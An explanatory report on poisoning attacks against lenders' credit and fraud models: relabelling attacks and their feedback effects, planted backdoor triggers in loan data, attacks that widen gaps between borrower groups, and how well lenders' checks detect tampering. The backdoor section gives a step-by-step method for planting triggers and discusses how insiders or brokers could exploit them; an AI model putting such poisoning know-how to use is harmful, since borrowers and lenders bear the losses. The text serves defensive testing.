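False labels that make safe borrowers look risky can have the opposite effect, because the lender stops lending to them and so gets no new outcomes to contradict the labels. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a quarter to nurses, and 40 of them default. An attacker relabels 200 repaid loans from the newest quarter as defaults. The four quarters now contain 360 defaults among 4,000 loans, or 9%, so the lender declines all nurses from then on. The table shows their recorded default rate if the attacker does nothing more.

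| Retraining | If labels arrive within the quarter | If labels arrive after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | No loans to nurses left | 4.0% |

When labels arrive quickly, the older, accurate quarters drop out of the training data and no new loans to nurses replace them, so nurses look riskier at each retraining even though the attack is over. With a year's delay, loans made before the lender stopped lending to nurses keep coming due. These replace the accurate quarters as they drop out and, by the fifth retraining, the falsified quarter too. The delay protects the lender here, but the lender has still turned away a year's worth of good customers, who might also share a legally protected characteristic. The effect on the training data comes later. By the ninth retraining, all four quarters come from the year in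 which the lender made no loans to nurses, so the model has to guess their risk from other borrowers.

If the attacker poisoned every quarter instead, the delay would not help, because the loans still coming due would carry false labels too.

A lender can protect itself by approving a few declined applicants at random. If it lent to 50 nurses a quarter, it would expect about 2 defaults at their true rate of 4% and about 12 at the false rate of 24%, so even this small sample would probably expose the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from a micro-lender and used it to test models on the full range of applicants. Few researchers have had it, presumably because the lender must accept extra losses to collect it.

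These are worked examples. There seems to be no published experiment that follows a poisoned lending model through several retrainings.

### Repeated retraining on real bank data

The nearest evidence comes from *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a study of bank transfers at the Politecnico di Milano. It used two datasets from an Italian bank, one with 583,920 genuine transfers from 2012 and 2013 and one with 470,950 from 2014 and 2015. Nearly all the frauds were synthetic, and the team added enough of them to make up about 1% of the transfers.

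Their simulated attacker controls victims' accounts through malware but can't set any labels. He studies a victim's past transfers, invents a fraudulent one that looks similar, and tests it on a stand-in for the bank's fraud model. If the stand-in flags the transfer, he lowers the amount and tries again. If the bank's own model then misses the fraud, the transfer enters the bank's training data as legitimate. The bank retrains its model every one or two weeks, and the attacker gradually raises the amounts.

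Each simulation lasted two months and had 30 victims. When the attacker had little or no knowledge of the bank's model, the bank caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. The attacker still stole between €41,995 and €388,342, and the missed frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. When the attacker knew the model completely, the bank never caught him, and he stole up to €1,029,231.

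The bank lost least when it used a random forest, either alone or combined with a second model that detects unusual transfers. It lost much more with logistic regression, a neural network or a support vector machine. But the two forest-based systems flagged 7% and 9% of legitimate transfers in ordinary testing, compared with 4% to 5% for the others. The bank may have lost less with them partly because they were more likely to flag any transfer, whether fraudulent or legitimate.

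Paladini and colleagues show that an attacker can steal more and more from a bank that keeps retraining, but it is less clear that retraining is the cause. They varied how often the bank retrained but did not test a bank that never retrained. The fraud models also use each customer's recent history, such as how many transfers went to the same account in the past 30 days. Once the bank has missed a few transfers to the attacker's account, later ones look more normal even if the model never changes. Retraining weekly rather than every two weeks mostly made little difference, which is weak evidence that the history mattered more than the retraining.

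Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. No victim complains during the two months, so only the bank's model can stop him. He also trains his stand-in model on the older of the two datasets, which comes from the same bank, even when he is assumed to know nothing about the bank's model. Paladini and colleagues concede that such data would be hard to get.

As a defence, the team added artificial frauds with correct labels to the training data. With retraining every two weeks, this reduced thefts in 35 of the 36 limited-knowledge tests, often to zero for XGBoost. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. Searching the training data for unusual records did not consistently help, because the attacker had made his transfers look ordinary.

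The results depend on how good the stand-in is. Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, combined several models into one stand-in and changed more details of each transfer. When the attacker had partial knowledge of the bank's system, the detection rate was 0% to 50%, compared with more than 58% in an earlier thesis by Monti. A tester whose attack has little effect may therefore have built it poorly.

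Of a lender's models, the fraud model is most like the Milan systems, because it retrains often and unnoticed fraud may enter its data as a legitimate application. The lending model has a protection that the simulated bank lacked, because a fraudster who doesn't repay a loan eventually appears in the data as a default, unless someone edits the label.

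## Can a planted pattern make a model approve chosen applicants?

The insider who relabelled home-repair defaults made loans easier to get for all home-repair applicants. Most of them would be strangers to the insider, and their defaults would eventually correct the model. A backdoor is more selective because it helps only applications that contain its trigger, a rare combination of field values. Researchers have planted backdoors in models trained on LendingClub loans with success rates close to 100%. But their main triggers used fields that applicants can't fill in, which matters more to a lender than the success rate does.

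### Planting a backdoor in a copy

A tester works through six steps:

1. Choose the trigger fields. The loan experiments use between one and six.
2. Choose the trigger values. A value outside the normal range appears only in poisoned records, so the model learns it easily, but a simple range check would find it. Values inside the range pass that check, so the tester combines several that rarely occur together.
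3. Write the values into a small share of the training records.
4. Set the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the tester picks records regardless of their outcome and labels them all as repaid. In a clean-label attack, the tester uses only loans that borrowers really did repay, and leaves the labels alone.
5. Retrain the model.
6. Score the same test applicants with and without the trigger, using both the poisoned model and the clean baseline.

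The tester needs all four numbers from the last step. Suppose the tester at the invented lender takes 1,000 later applicants whom the clean baseline declines.

| | Clean baseline approves | Poisoned model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0 | 20 |
| Same records with the trigger | 300 | 900 |

The clean baseline already approves 30% of applicants with the trigger values, because those values happen to look safe, so the planted rule adds only 60 percentage points. The 20 approvals without the trigger could be ordinary variation between training runs.

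### Near-total success on LendingClub data

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed public test on loan data in *Tabdoor*. They used 588,892 LendingClub loans with 60 numeric and 8 categorical fields, and left out fields that investors couldn't see before a loan was issued. They trained three neural networks on about 377,000 of the loans. All three adapt the transformer, the design behind most language models, to tables. Without poisoning, the networks classified 66% to 67% of loans correctly, on data with equal numbers of good and bad loans. The simulated attacker could read and alter the training data but knew nothing about the model.

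The first experiment used one numeric field at a time as the trigger, set above its highest normal value. With 3% of the training records poisoned, or about 11,300 loans, even the least effective field had a success rate of about 100% on every model. At lower rates, success depended heavily on the field. Across the study's datasets, one field could need at least 20 times as many poisoned records as another. Fields whose values cluster tightly tended to work better, presumably because an extreme value stands out more. On the loan data, a field's importance to the model had no clear link to how well it worked as a trigger.

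Using two or three fields instead of one reduced the number of poisoned records needed, but only slightly. Once the poisoning rate passed 0.5%, or about 1,900 loans, most versions succeeded nearly every time.

In the stealthier version, Pleiter and colleagues set three fields to their most common values (grade 2, sub-grade 10 and an interest rate of 10.99%), but no loan in the data had all three. This also reached a success rate close to 100%, though it took a poisoning rate of up to 3%. The model has more to learn because none of the values should activate the backdoor alone.

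Leaving the labels unchanged required about twice the poisoning rate, but the two rates may be shares of different totals. In an example from their forest data, Pleiter and colleagues calculate the clean-label rate as a share of the target class only. If they did the same for loans, where each class is half the data, twice the rate would mean roughly the same number of poisoned records.

None of this changed the models' accuracy on unaltered loans much. A later version of the study added XGBoost, which gave similar results, and DeepFM, a neural network used to predict clicks on adverts. DeepFM's results varied more across its five runs.

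### Two reasons to discount those figures

The reported success rates include records on which the model would have given the attacker's output without an attack. Pleiter and colleagues noticed this when smaller triggers appeared to work better than larger ones at very low poisoning rates. They reason that a clean model with 70% accuracy already gets 30% of records wrong, and in a two-class problem the wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. The loan models would therefore show a success rate of about a third with no attack.

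Important fields can raise that starting point much further. When the team changed only the sub-grade to a value near the trigger, a clean model put more than 90% of the loans in one class. On the team's particle-physics data, clean models gave the attacker's output for nearly 90% of records with the trigger made of ordinary values.

The balanced data also made the attack easier than it would be at most lenders. In a logistic regression, a planted "repaid" record would shift the weights in proportion to the default risk the model predicts for it. That risk averages 50% when half the loans are bad, but only 5% at the invented lender, where 5% of loans default. This is only a rough guide because the published tests used other kinds of models, but a planted record would change any model less if it already predicted that nearly everyone would repay.

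Some lenders balance their training data too, but an attacker who edits stored records must do so before the lender draws its sample. Suppose the invented lender trains on all 10,000 defaults and a random 10,000 of its 190,000 repaid loans. To get the trigger into 3% of those 20,000 records, the attacker would have to plant it in about 11,400 stored loans marked as repaid. That is 5.7% of the loan book, nearly double the highest rate that seemed plausible for an insider.

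### Triggers that include categories

Fields such as loan purpose and home ownership are awkward for an attacker who wants to optimise a trigger, because a program can't move "car repair" slightly towards "wedding". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, get around this by giving each category a number based on how common it is. If the most common category appears c_max times and another appears c times, the second one becomes

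$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

The most common category becomes 0 and a category that appears only once becomes 1. Small offsets separate categories with the same count.

The program then searches for a single set of changes that, when added to any record, pushes a trained model towards the attacker's chosen output. The search penalises changes that take a record far from the most common values. The program adds these changes to randomly chosen training records, relabels them, and converts the numbers back into real categories. Because the program adds the changes to each record's own values, the poisoned records don't all look alike.

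The study tested four models, XGBoost and three neural networks, on five datasets. Two of the datasets come from banking and a third covers personal income, but none concerns credit decisions. The table gives the range across the four models, with either class as the attacker's target and 1% of the records poisoned.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy, clean models | Accuracy, poisoned models | Attack success rate |
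|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Whether a customer opens a term deposit | 82–87% | 84–87% | 85–99%, with one exception |
| Card fraud | Whether a payment is fraudulent | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7–100% |
| Census income | Whether a person has a high income | 85–86% | 85–86% | 83–99% |

The exception is a printed success rate of 10.00%, probably a misprint for 100%, since the same attack reached 100% at the next poisoning rate.

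The card-fraud figures may be the least informative, though they look the most impressive. About 99.8% of the payments are legitimate, so unless Tajalli and colleagues left those payments out when they measured success, a model that ignored the trigger would still call about 99.8% of the altered payments legitimate. The attack also made models call nearly every altered payment fraudulent. Few fraudsters would want that result, but it is stronger evidence that the trigger works.

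XGBoost is the most relevant model for lenders. Tajalli and colleagues optimised the trigger on one of the neural networks and then used it against XGBoost, where it succeeded 94% to 95% of the time on the bank-marketing data. The attacker therefore didn't need to know which model the bank used. Access to data mattered more, since success at a 2% poisoning rate ranged from 52% to 83% when the attacker could see only a tenth of the bank-marketing data.

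The same experiments cast some doubt on the earlier ordinary-value trigger. At 2% poisoning, Tajalli and colleagues found that it succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time on the census data and 24% to 99% on the bank-marketing data. The trigger was a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well. Both datasets are also small. Poisoning 2% of the census training data changes only 520 records, compared with 11,300 loans for 3% of the LendingClub training data, and the number of poisoned records may matter as much as their share. Tajalli and colleagues also failed to reproduce another team's backdoor for DeepFM, which was published without code.

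Retraining may weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. The team shifted the values of a quarter of the census fields in a quarter of the training records and all the test records, then retrained two of the models. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against one model but only 19% of the time against the other, compared with 97% without the shift.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, a newer study, tested models that receive labelled examples with each request instead of training on them. With 10 poisoned rows among 2,000 examples, the attack had success rates of 96% and 99.7% on two such models. The data was network traffic, and the trigger set fields to 10 standard deviations above their average, which a lender's range checks would probably catch. The study also simulated a weaker attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include. Filling up to 20% of the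 examples with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. This is mildly reassuring about applicants who can add only real loans, although the weaker attacker was trying to degrade the model rather than plant a trigger.

### When several lenders train one model

In federated training, each lender trains on its own loans and sends the resulting model changes to a central server, which averages them. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked whether several dishonest members could plant a backdoor together. They divided LendingClub data by US state, with the District of Columbia as a 51st group, and treated each group as a separate institution. Ten institutions participated in each round of training.

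Three attackers split a six-field trigger, each planting two of the fields in its own records, so no attacker's data contained the whole trigger. The finished model still responded to all six fields together, and more strongly than when a single attacker had planted the full trigger. In one version, each attacker contributed only once but multiplied its changes by 30 so that averaging wouldn't dilute them. Twenty rounds later, the trigger still worked 86% of the time, while the success rate of a trigger made of the most important fields had dropped to zero.

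These attackers controlled their own training as well as their data, and in a typical setting they poisoned 10 of every 64 records they trained on. Two methods the server can use to combine contributions while reducing the influence of unusual ones didn't stop the attack on the loan data, but two stricter methods, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, did. Xie and colleagues suggest that honest members agree quickly on a simple task like this one, which makes it harder for malicious changes to succeed.

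The model sorted existing loans into nine statuses, such as "current" or "late", so it wasn't making lending decisions either. Its most important inputs included the principal still outstanding. The attackers' target status was "Does not meet the credit policy. Status: Fully Paid", which covers fewer than 0.1% of the loans. Assigning a loan to this status doesn't approve an applicant.

According to *SADBA* (2025), these split triggers work mainly in small federations, because large ones dilute each attacker's share. That limit is unlikely to protect lenders, since a group of banks training a model together would probably be small.

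### Could an applicant carry the trigger?

A trigger has to appear first in the training records and later in a live credit application. The experiments insert it directly into the test records, but in real lending somebody has to get it into the application.

| Loan experiment | Trigger fields | Trigger values | Who fills them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiter and colleagues, unusual values | Grade, sub-grade, interest rate | 8, 39, 34.089% | The lender |
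| Pleiter and colleagues, ordinary values | Grade, sub-grade, interest rate | 2, 10, 10.99% | The lender |
| Xie and colleagues | Accounts 120 days late, accounts 90 days late, bankruptcies, negative public records, accounts now overdue, tax liens | 10, 80, 20, 100, 20, 100 | The credit bureau |

LendingClub assigned the grade and the interest rate after assessing the borrower. An investor choosing among approved loans can use these fields, but a lender's own model is supposed to produce them, so they normally wouldn't exist when it scores an applicant. The ordinary-value trigger may also be easy to detect. LendingClub priced loans by sub-grade, so a combination that never occurs in 588,892 loans is probably one its price list didn't allow, and checking the rate against the sub-grade would find it.

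The federated trigger is even stranger, because an applicant would need a credit bureau file with 20 bankruptcies and 100 tax liens to carry it. Most lenders would decline that person under a fixed rule, whatever the model predicted.

Access to the stored data doesn't solve this problem for an insider. They could plant false bureau values in old records, but the lender pulls a fresh file from the bureau when an accomplice applies. Someone who can also change the live file could make the accomplice look creditworthy and wouldn't need a backdoor. Someone who can enter a grade or rate on a live application may be able to approve the loan by hand.

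A backdoor therefore makes most sense when it uses fields from the application form, such as the loan purpose, term or job title. An insider could plant a combination of values for these fields in the training data once, and accomplices could use it long after the insider had left. No one would have to override a decision, so the individual loans would show no sign of tampering.

A broker may be an even better fit, because brokers fill in both kinds of record. They could write the trigger on strong customers' forms, wait for those customers to repay, and later write it on weak customers' forms. This clean-label attack requires no access to the lender's systems. But the strong customers' records would change the model very little, since it already predicts that they will repay. Pleiter and colleagues tested unchanged labels only with a single field set outside its normal range. None of the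 loan experiments combines unchanged labels, ordinary values and fields that a broker controls, so this most plausible version remains untested.

### What would make it a practical risk?

Before describing a backdoor as a practical risk to the lender, a tester should be able to show that:

- the same attacker, or people working together, can write the trigger in both the training records and a live application
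- the trigger survives the lender's checks and data preparation at both points, including any step that groups values into bands or replaces stated figures with verified ones
- the clean baseline declines most of the test applicants even after the tester adds the trigger
- the attack works on the lender's own type of model, at its real default rate and with a number of poisoned records that the attacker could plausibly produce
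- the result holds over repeated training runs, and few honest applicants carry the trigger by chance
- the approval survives the rest of the lending process, such as fixed rules on bankruptcy and manual review near the cut-off.

The invented test above meets the third condition, because the clean baseline declines 700 of the 1,000 applicants who carry the trigger. But suppose the trigger includes a stated income, and the lender replaces it with the income shown in bank records. If the poisoned model then approves only 310 of the 1,000, against the clean baseline's 300, the backdoor is real but almost useless to an applicant. It would become useful again if the lender stopped verifying incomes.

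## Can poisoning harm one group of borrowers while overall accuracy holds?

A backdoor helps the few applicants who carry its trigger, but poisoning can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the attacker, like the nurses whom the invented lender stopped serving after someone relabelled 200 of their loans. The lender's overall figures may hardly change. If the harmed group shares a protected characteristic such as race or sex, this becomes a fair-lending problem. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* that an attacker may want to discredit a model by making it look unfair, or may profit from biased credit decisions.

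### A nine-point drop for 5% of applicants

Suppose 2,000 of the invented lender's 40,000 later applications come from one group. Poisoning lowers that group's approval rate from 54% to 45% and leaves everyone else's at 60%.

| | Clean baseline | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Group members approved, out of 2,000 | 1,080 (54%) | 900 (45%) |
| Others approved, out of 38,000 | 22,800 (60%) | 22,800 (60%) |
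| All approvals, out of 40,000 | 23,880 (59.7%) | 23,700 (59.25%) |
| Approval-rate ratio | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The approval-rate ratio is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio, a threshold taken from the US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination.

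The 180 lost approvals are fewer than the 400 decisions on which two clean models disagree, so someone looking only at the totals might attribute them to ordinary variation. Within the group, though, two clean models would probably disagree on only about 20 people, and in both directions.

The approval-rate ratio doesn't account for risk, and even an accurate model may approve some groups less often than others. The difference in error rates compares applicants with the same repayment outcome. Suppose 1,900 of the group's 2,000 applicants would have repaid. The clean baseline wrongly declines 855 of them (45%), and the poisoned model wrongly declines 1,026 (54%). If both models wrongly decline 39% of applicants outside the group who would have repaid, poisoning widens the difference from 6 percentage points to 15. A tester can make the same comparison for applicants who would have defaulted.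 Unlike the approval-rate ratio, these comparisons need repayment labels, and because of selective labels, the lender has to estimate which declined applicants would have repaid.

Both measures require the tester to know which borrowers belong to the group. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, so testers often have to guess these from names and addresses.

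### Aiming the search at the gap

The poisoning search described earlier looks for records that raise a model's total error. To attack the gap between groups, the tester keeps the search and changes what it maximises. Solans and colleagues do this by giving a clean validation set artificial labels. They mark everyone in the disadvantaged group as "approve" and everyone else as "decline", then maximise the model's error on those labels:

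$$\max_{P}\; \sum_{i \in \text{group}} \ell(x_i, \text{approve};\, \theta^*) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{others}} \ell(x_j, \text{decline};\, \theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the error on one applicant, and θ* is the set of the poisoned model's parameters. The model gets these labels wrong by declining the first group and approving the second. The weight λ is the size of the group divided by the number of other applicants. At the invented lender, λ is 2,000/38,000, or 1/19, so an error on a group member counts 19 times as much as an error on anyone else.

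Mehrabi and colleagues add a second term to the usual error instead:

$$\text{usual error} \;+\; w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (z_i - \bar{z})\, d_{\theta^*}(x_i)$$

The value z is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group, and d measures how far the applicant is on the approved side of the model's boundary. The second term grows as the model moves one group further onto the approved side than the other. A larger weight w gives this gap more influence on the search.

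Neither formula includes a safeguard for overall accuracy, and the second gives an attack a higher score for lowering it. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) account for accuracy at the end. They generate 100 candidate sets of poisoned records and score each on how much it widens the gap and how it changes accuracy, weighting a loss of accuracy twice as heavily as a gain.

### The attack on offender data

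Solans and colleagues' real dataset covered 6,167 offenders in Florida, labelled by whether police rearrested them within two years. They used no lending data. Their poisoning attack on logistic regression widened the gap between groups with a modest loss of accuracy. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected the gap much less. When the attacker had to optimise the poisoned records on a substitute model, the results became erratic and accuracy dropped sharply once the poisoned share passed about 20%.

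Records optimised against logistic regression also had less effect on decision trees and random forests. This is mildly encouraging for lenders that use tree models, although the team didn't try an attack designed for those models.

On artificial data, the gap widened in an unexpected way. The attack slightly reduced the share of disadvantaged people the model wrongly refused, but caused a larger increase in the share of advantaged people it wrongly accepted. A lender in that position would be making more bad loans to the advantaged group rather than turning away more good customers from the disadvantaged group. The tester therefore needs to report each group's error rates as well as the difference.

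### German Credit is too small to settle much

Mehrabi and colleagues included German Credit in their tests, with 800 loans for training and 200 for testing. They added at most one poisoned record for each clean one. Besides the search, they tried a simpler "anchoring" attack, which copies a genuine record and gives the copies the opposite label. It labels copies of a good borrower from the disadvantaged group as bad, and copies of a bad borrower from the advantaged group as good. Both attacks widened the gap between groups, but the paper reports the results only in charts.

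Chan and Tong repeated the anchoring attack on German Credit and compared it with their own attack, which adds records that are each labeled to match its group. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, with 800 poisoned records (a poisoning rate of 50%).

| Model | Attack | Accuracy | Gap in predicted outcomes | Largest difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
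| Logistic regression | Chan and Tong | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Decision tree | Anchoring | −10.0 | −4.1 | +21.4 |
| Decision tree | Chan and Tong | −21.5 | +63.7 | +76.5 |

At this rate, Chan and Tong's attack cut accuracy on German Credit by 18.5 to 41 points across the four types of model they tested, and no lender would use such a model. They describe the attack as using a small fraction of poisoned records and preserving performance, but neither was true here. The anchoring attack on logistic regression comes closer to harming one group while overall accuracy holds, but it still required one false loan for every real one.

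The attacks also had advantages they wouldn't have against a lender's model. Chan and Tong's models use group membership as an input, so they can learn to predict the outcome from that field alone, but a US lender can't legally score people by race or sex. The anchoring attack relies on copies of two records, and most of those copies would disappear if the lender removed duplicates.

Even without these problems, 200 test loans are too few to measure a gap precisely. If the test loans resemble the training data, about 64 come from the smaller group, and about 23 of those have the rarer outcome. Changing one decision among those 23 moves the error rate for that outcome by more than four percentage points. The documentation page *credit* also notes that the dataset heavily oversamples bad loans, which make up 30% of it, six times the share at the invented lender.

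Both studies split borrowers by gender, but these groups are doubtful because, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*, the corrected version of the data, sex cannot be recovered from the field that combines it with marital status. Chan and Tong also seem to have treated bad credit as the positive outcome, which would make their "advantaged" group the one with more bad loans. Their attack can clearly separate two sets of borrowers, but the results don't show how a poisoned model would treat women.

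### Small groups need few false records

An experiment on census data better shows how few records an attacker might need. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) used 48,843 records to train a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They defined groups either by education, race and gender or by having a program cluster similar people. Then they added records resembling the group's members but with the wrong label. This is close to relabelling one segment's loans, except that the attacker adds records and can't edit existing ones.

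When attackers added as many false records as a cluster had real ones, the error rate rose by an average of 34 points in the five worst-hit clusters and by about 1.4 points for everyone else. The clusters averaged about 45 people, so the false records in each attack amounted to well under 1% of the training data. In one matched group, Black women who had finished high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when false records outnumbered real ones two to one.

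These are the worst results from many small groups, so luck probably inflates them. In the worst-hit matched group, doubling the number of false records reduced the damage from 47 points to 25. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the way neural networks train, but with so few people in each group, chance could easily contribute. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks and found that groups in the same census data also differ widely in how easy they are to poison, so a tester can't assume that a result for one group applies to another.

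Leaving race and sex out of the model may not prevent this kind of attack. Jagielski and colleagues also poisoned a model that classified faces by gender from pixels alone. Its accuracy for people over 60 of Latino or Middle Eastern origin dropped from 100% to 60%. A lending model might similarly distinguish a group by postcodes, jobs and types of credit, though an experiment with photographs is weak evidence of that.

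### Repairing the gap can make a model easier to poison

A lender that finds a gap between groups' results might retrain the model with a fairness constraint, which limits the size of that gap on the training data. The constraint makes the model depend heavily on the smaller group's records.

Suppose the group has 10,000 of the invented lender's 200,000 past loans, and the constraint requires equal approval rates. The model would approve 60% of the group and 60% of the other borrowers. An insider then adds 1,000 false records of group members with terrible credit who defaulted. A model without the constraint would hardly change, because it already predicted that such people would default. But the group's approval rate on the training data is now 6,000 out of 11,000, or 54.5%. To satisfy the constraint, the lender's new model must approve 600 more group members, decline about 10,400 more of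 the other borrowers, or do some of both.

The best experimental support comes from *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020), which used the census and offender datasets. When the attacker controlled 10% of the training data, models with fairness constraints lost more accuracy than models without them. The constrained models also became less fair on test data.

This may not matter much to a lender, because a 10% share is implausibly high for an insider and neither dataset contains loans. Some of the theory assumes an even stronger attacker. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) describes earlier work in which the attacker knows the training method and all the remaining data, and can replace a random share of the records with anything. Dropping the constraint is not a defence, since the attacks on German Credit and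 the census data all succeeded against models without one. If the group's records are accurate, a constraint could block an attack like the one that lowered the ratio to 0.75. A lender considering a constraint can train models with and without it on the same poisoned copy of the data and compare them.

### Declined applicants may get the wrong reasons

US lenders generally have to tell declined applicants the main reasons for the decision. Suppose the invented lender gives as the main reason the field that most raises the applicant's log-odds of default relative to an average borrower. One applicant has high card balances, which add 0.4, and has been in her job only a short time, which adds 0.2. Her predicted risk is 9%, so she is declined under the 8% cut-off. A poisoned model adds another 0.3 for a short time in the job, perhaps because recent job changes are common in the target group.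 That field now adds 0.5, so her risk rises to 11.8% and the main reason in her letter changes from her card balances to her time in the job.

Both models decline her, so she doesn't count as a flipped decision, but the poisoned model makes it much harder for her to qualify. If each percentage point of her card limit in use adds 0.02, she would have to pay off about $2,140 on a $10,000 limit, compared with about $640 under the clean model. The letter describes the poisoned model correctly, so neither she nor the person who sends it has any obvious reason to question it.

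The cost of recourse is the effort needed to reverse a decision. According to *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), an attacker can add records that increase this effort for everyone, one group or a single person. A tester can check for this by comparing the same declined applicants' reasons for denial and the changes they would need for approval under the clean and poisoned models, allowing for the usual variation between clean models.

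### The law on unequal effects

Under a doctrine called disparate impact, US regulators used to be able to act against a lender whose neutral rules hurt a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from Regulation B in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing it, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

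Testers still have legal reasons to measure group effects. The new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that someone designed or applied as proxies for a protected characteristic with the intention of helping or harming people. An attacker could plant such a proxy, though it is unclear whether the lender would be liable for the attacker's intent. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims also survive under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by homes, and that the rule does not change state laws. The invented lender makes personal loans, so state law matters most to it.

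The federal position could change again. On October 29, 2026, two civil rights and community groups sued to challenge the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups.

EU equality directives still prohibit indirect discrimination by race or sex in the supply of services, which includes neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Once its requirements for high-risk systems apply, they will cover bias in training data and protection against data poisoning.

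## Would the lender's own checks catch the poisoning?

The damage estimates so far assume that nobody notices the false records. But lenders already run checks that might catch some of them, such as verifying applicants' incomes and tracking which loans default. The security tester can run those checks on the poisoned copy and count how many false records they catch.

### Running the checks blind

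The staff who run the checks shouldn't know which records are false. Ideally, they also check an unaltered copy without knowing which copy is which, because people who expect tampering look harder than usual. The tester keeps the list of false records until the staff have finished, then works out three results:

- **Share caught** is the share of the false records that a check flags.
- **False alarms** are the honest records that it flags.
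- **Time to detection** runs from the day the false records enter the data to the day someone raises the alarm. It matters most whether that day comes before the retrained model goes into use.

Suppose the tester repeats the invented attack that relabelled 200 builders' defaults as repaid. A filter that flags 80% of the false records and 1% of the correct ones would flag 160 false records and 1,998 correct ones. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 18 weeks to review them all. The lender would probably review only a sample, and so confirm far fewer than 160 false records.

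The tester should also delete the flagged records, retrain the model and measure the remaining damage, because a filter that finds more false records doesn't always give a safer model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on 50,000 pictures with a backdoor attack that changes only the labels. On two of the attack's four versions, an existing method was better than their own filter at ranking false labels as suspicious. But on one version, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often against the model retrained after the existing method as against the model retrained after their filter.

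### Checks on applicants

Identity and income checks, which come first, can catch invented applicants and inflated incomes, but they would miss all 200 relabelled builders, who are real people with genuine documents.

The tester can't send invented people through a live credit bureau, so this part of the test has to be a paper exercise. The tester lists the evidence that the lender's procedure requires for each false record and asks a reviewer whether the record would pass. The result probably overstates how well the lender's checks work, because a reviewer looks harder at a file in an exercise than at one of dozens on an ordinary day.

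Next, the lender searches for duplicates and for clusters of applications that share an address, a bank account or nearly all their field values. This should work well against a ring that submits 100 near-identical applications. But couples also share addresses and accounts. If 4% of the invented lender's borrowers live with another borrower, a search for shared addresses flags 8,000 records from honest borrowers. Sorting the clusters by size helps, because household clusters are usually much smaller than the ring's.

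### Comparing labels with payments

Comparing the repayment labels in the training data with the payments in the loan system will expose all 200 false labels if the tester changed only the training data.

Some honest labels will disagree too, because payments post late and staff correct old accounts. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, for a total of 1,200 disagreements. Builders have 2% of the loans, so they should account for about 20 of the honest disagreements. Adding the 200 poisoned labels brings their count to about 220, which anyone who sorted the list by job would notice.

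The comparison won't reveal the poisoning if the tester also changed the loan system and made the payments match. The lender then has to rely on its change log or on outside evidence, such as bank statements. The tester should run both versions and report the results separately, because a single figure for the share caught would hide the difference between them.

### A damaging attack can barely move the stability index

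Many lenders check whether their applicants' scores have shifted by using the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compute

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (a-e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

where e is the share of applicants in a band in the reference period and a is the new share. No term can be negative, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

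In the invented attack, the poisoned model approved 680 of 800 builders instead of 480. Suppose nobody else's score changed among the 40,000 applicants. The shares in each band might look like this:

| Predicted risk | All, reference | All, new | Builders, reference | Builders, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 20% | 20.6% | 10% | 40% |
| 2% to 4% | 25% | 25.2% | 20% | 30% |
| 4% to 8% | 15% | 14.7% | 30% | 15% |
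| 8% to 16% | 22% | 21.65% | 27.5% | 10% |
| 16% or more | 18% | 17.85% | 12.5% | 5% |
| **PSI** | | **0.0003** | | **0.81** |

The index for all applicants is about 300 times too small to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because two random batches of 40,000 applicants from the same population would give an index of about 0.0002 on average. An index of incomes or loan purposes would be exactly zero, because the insider changed only the labels.

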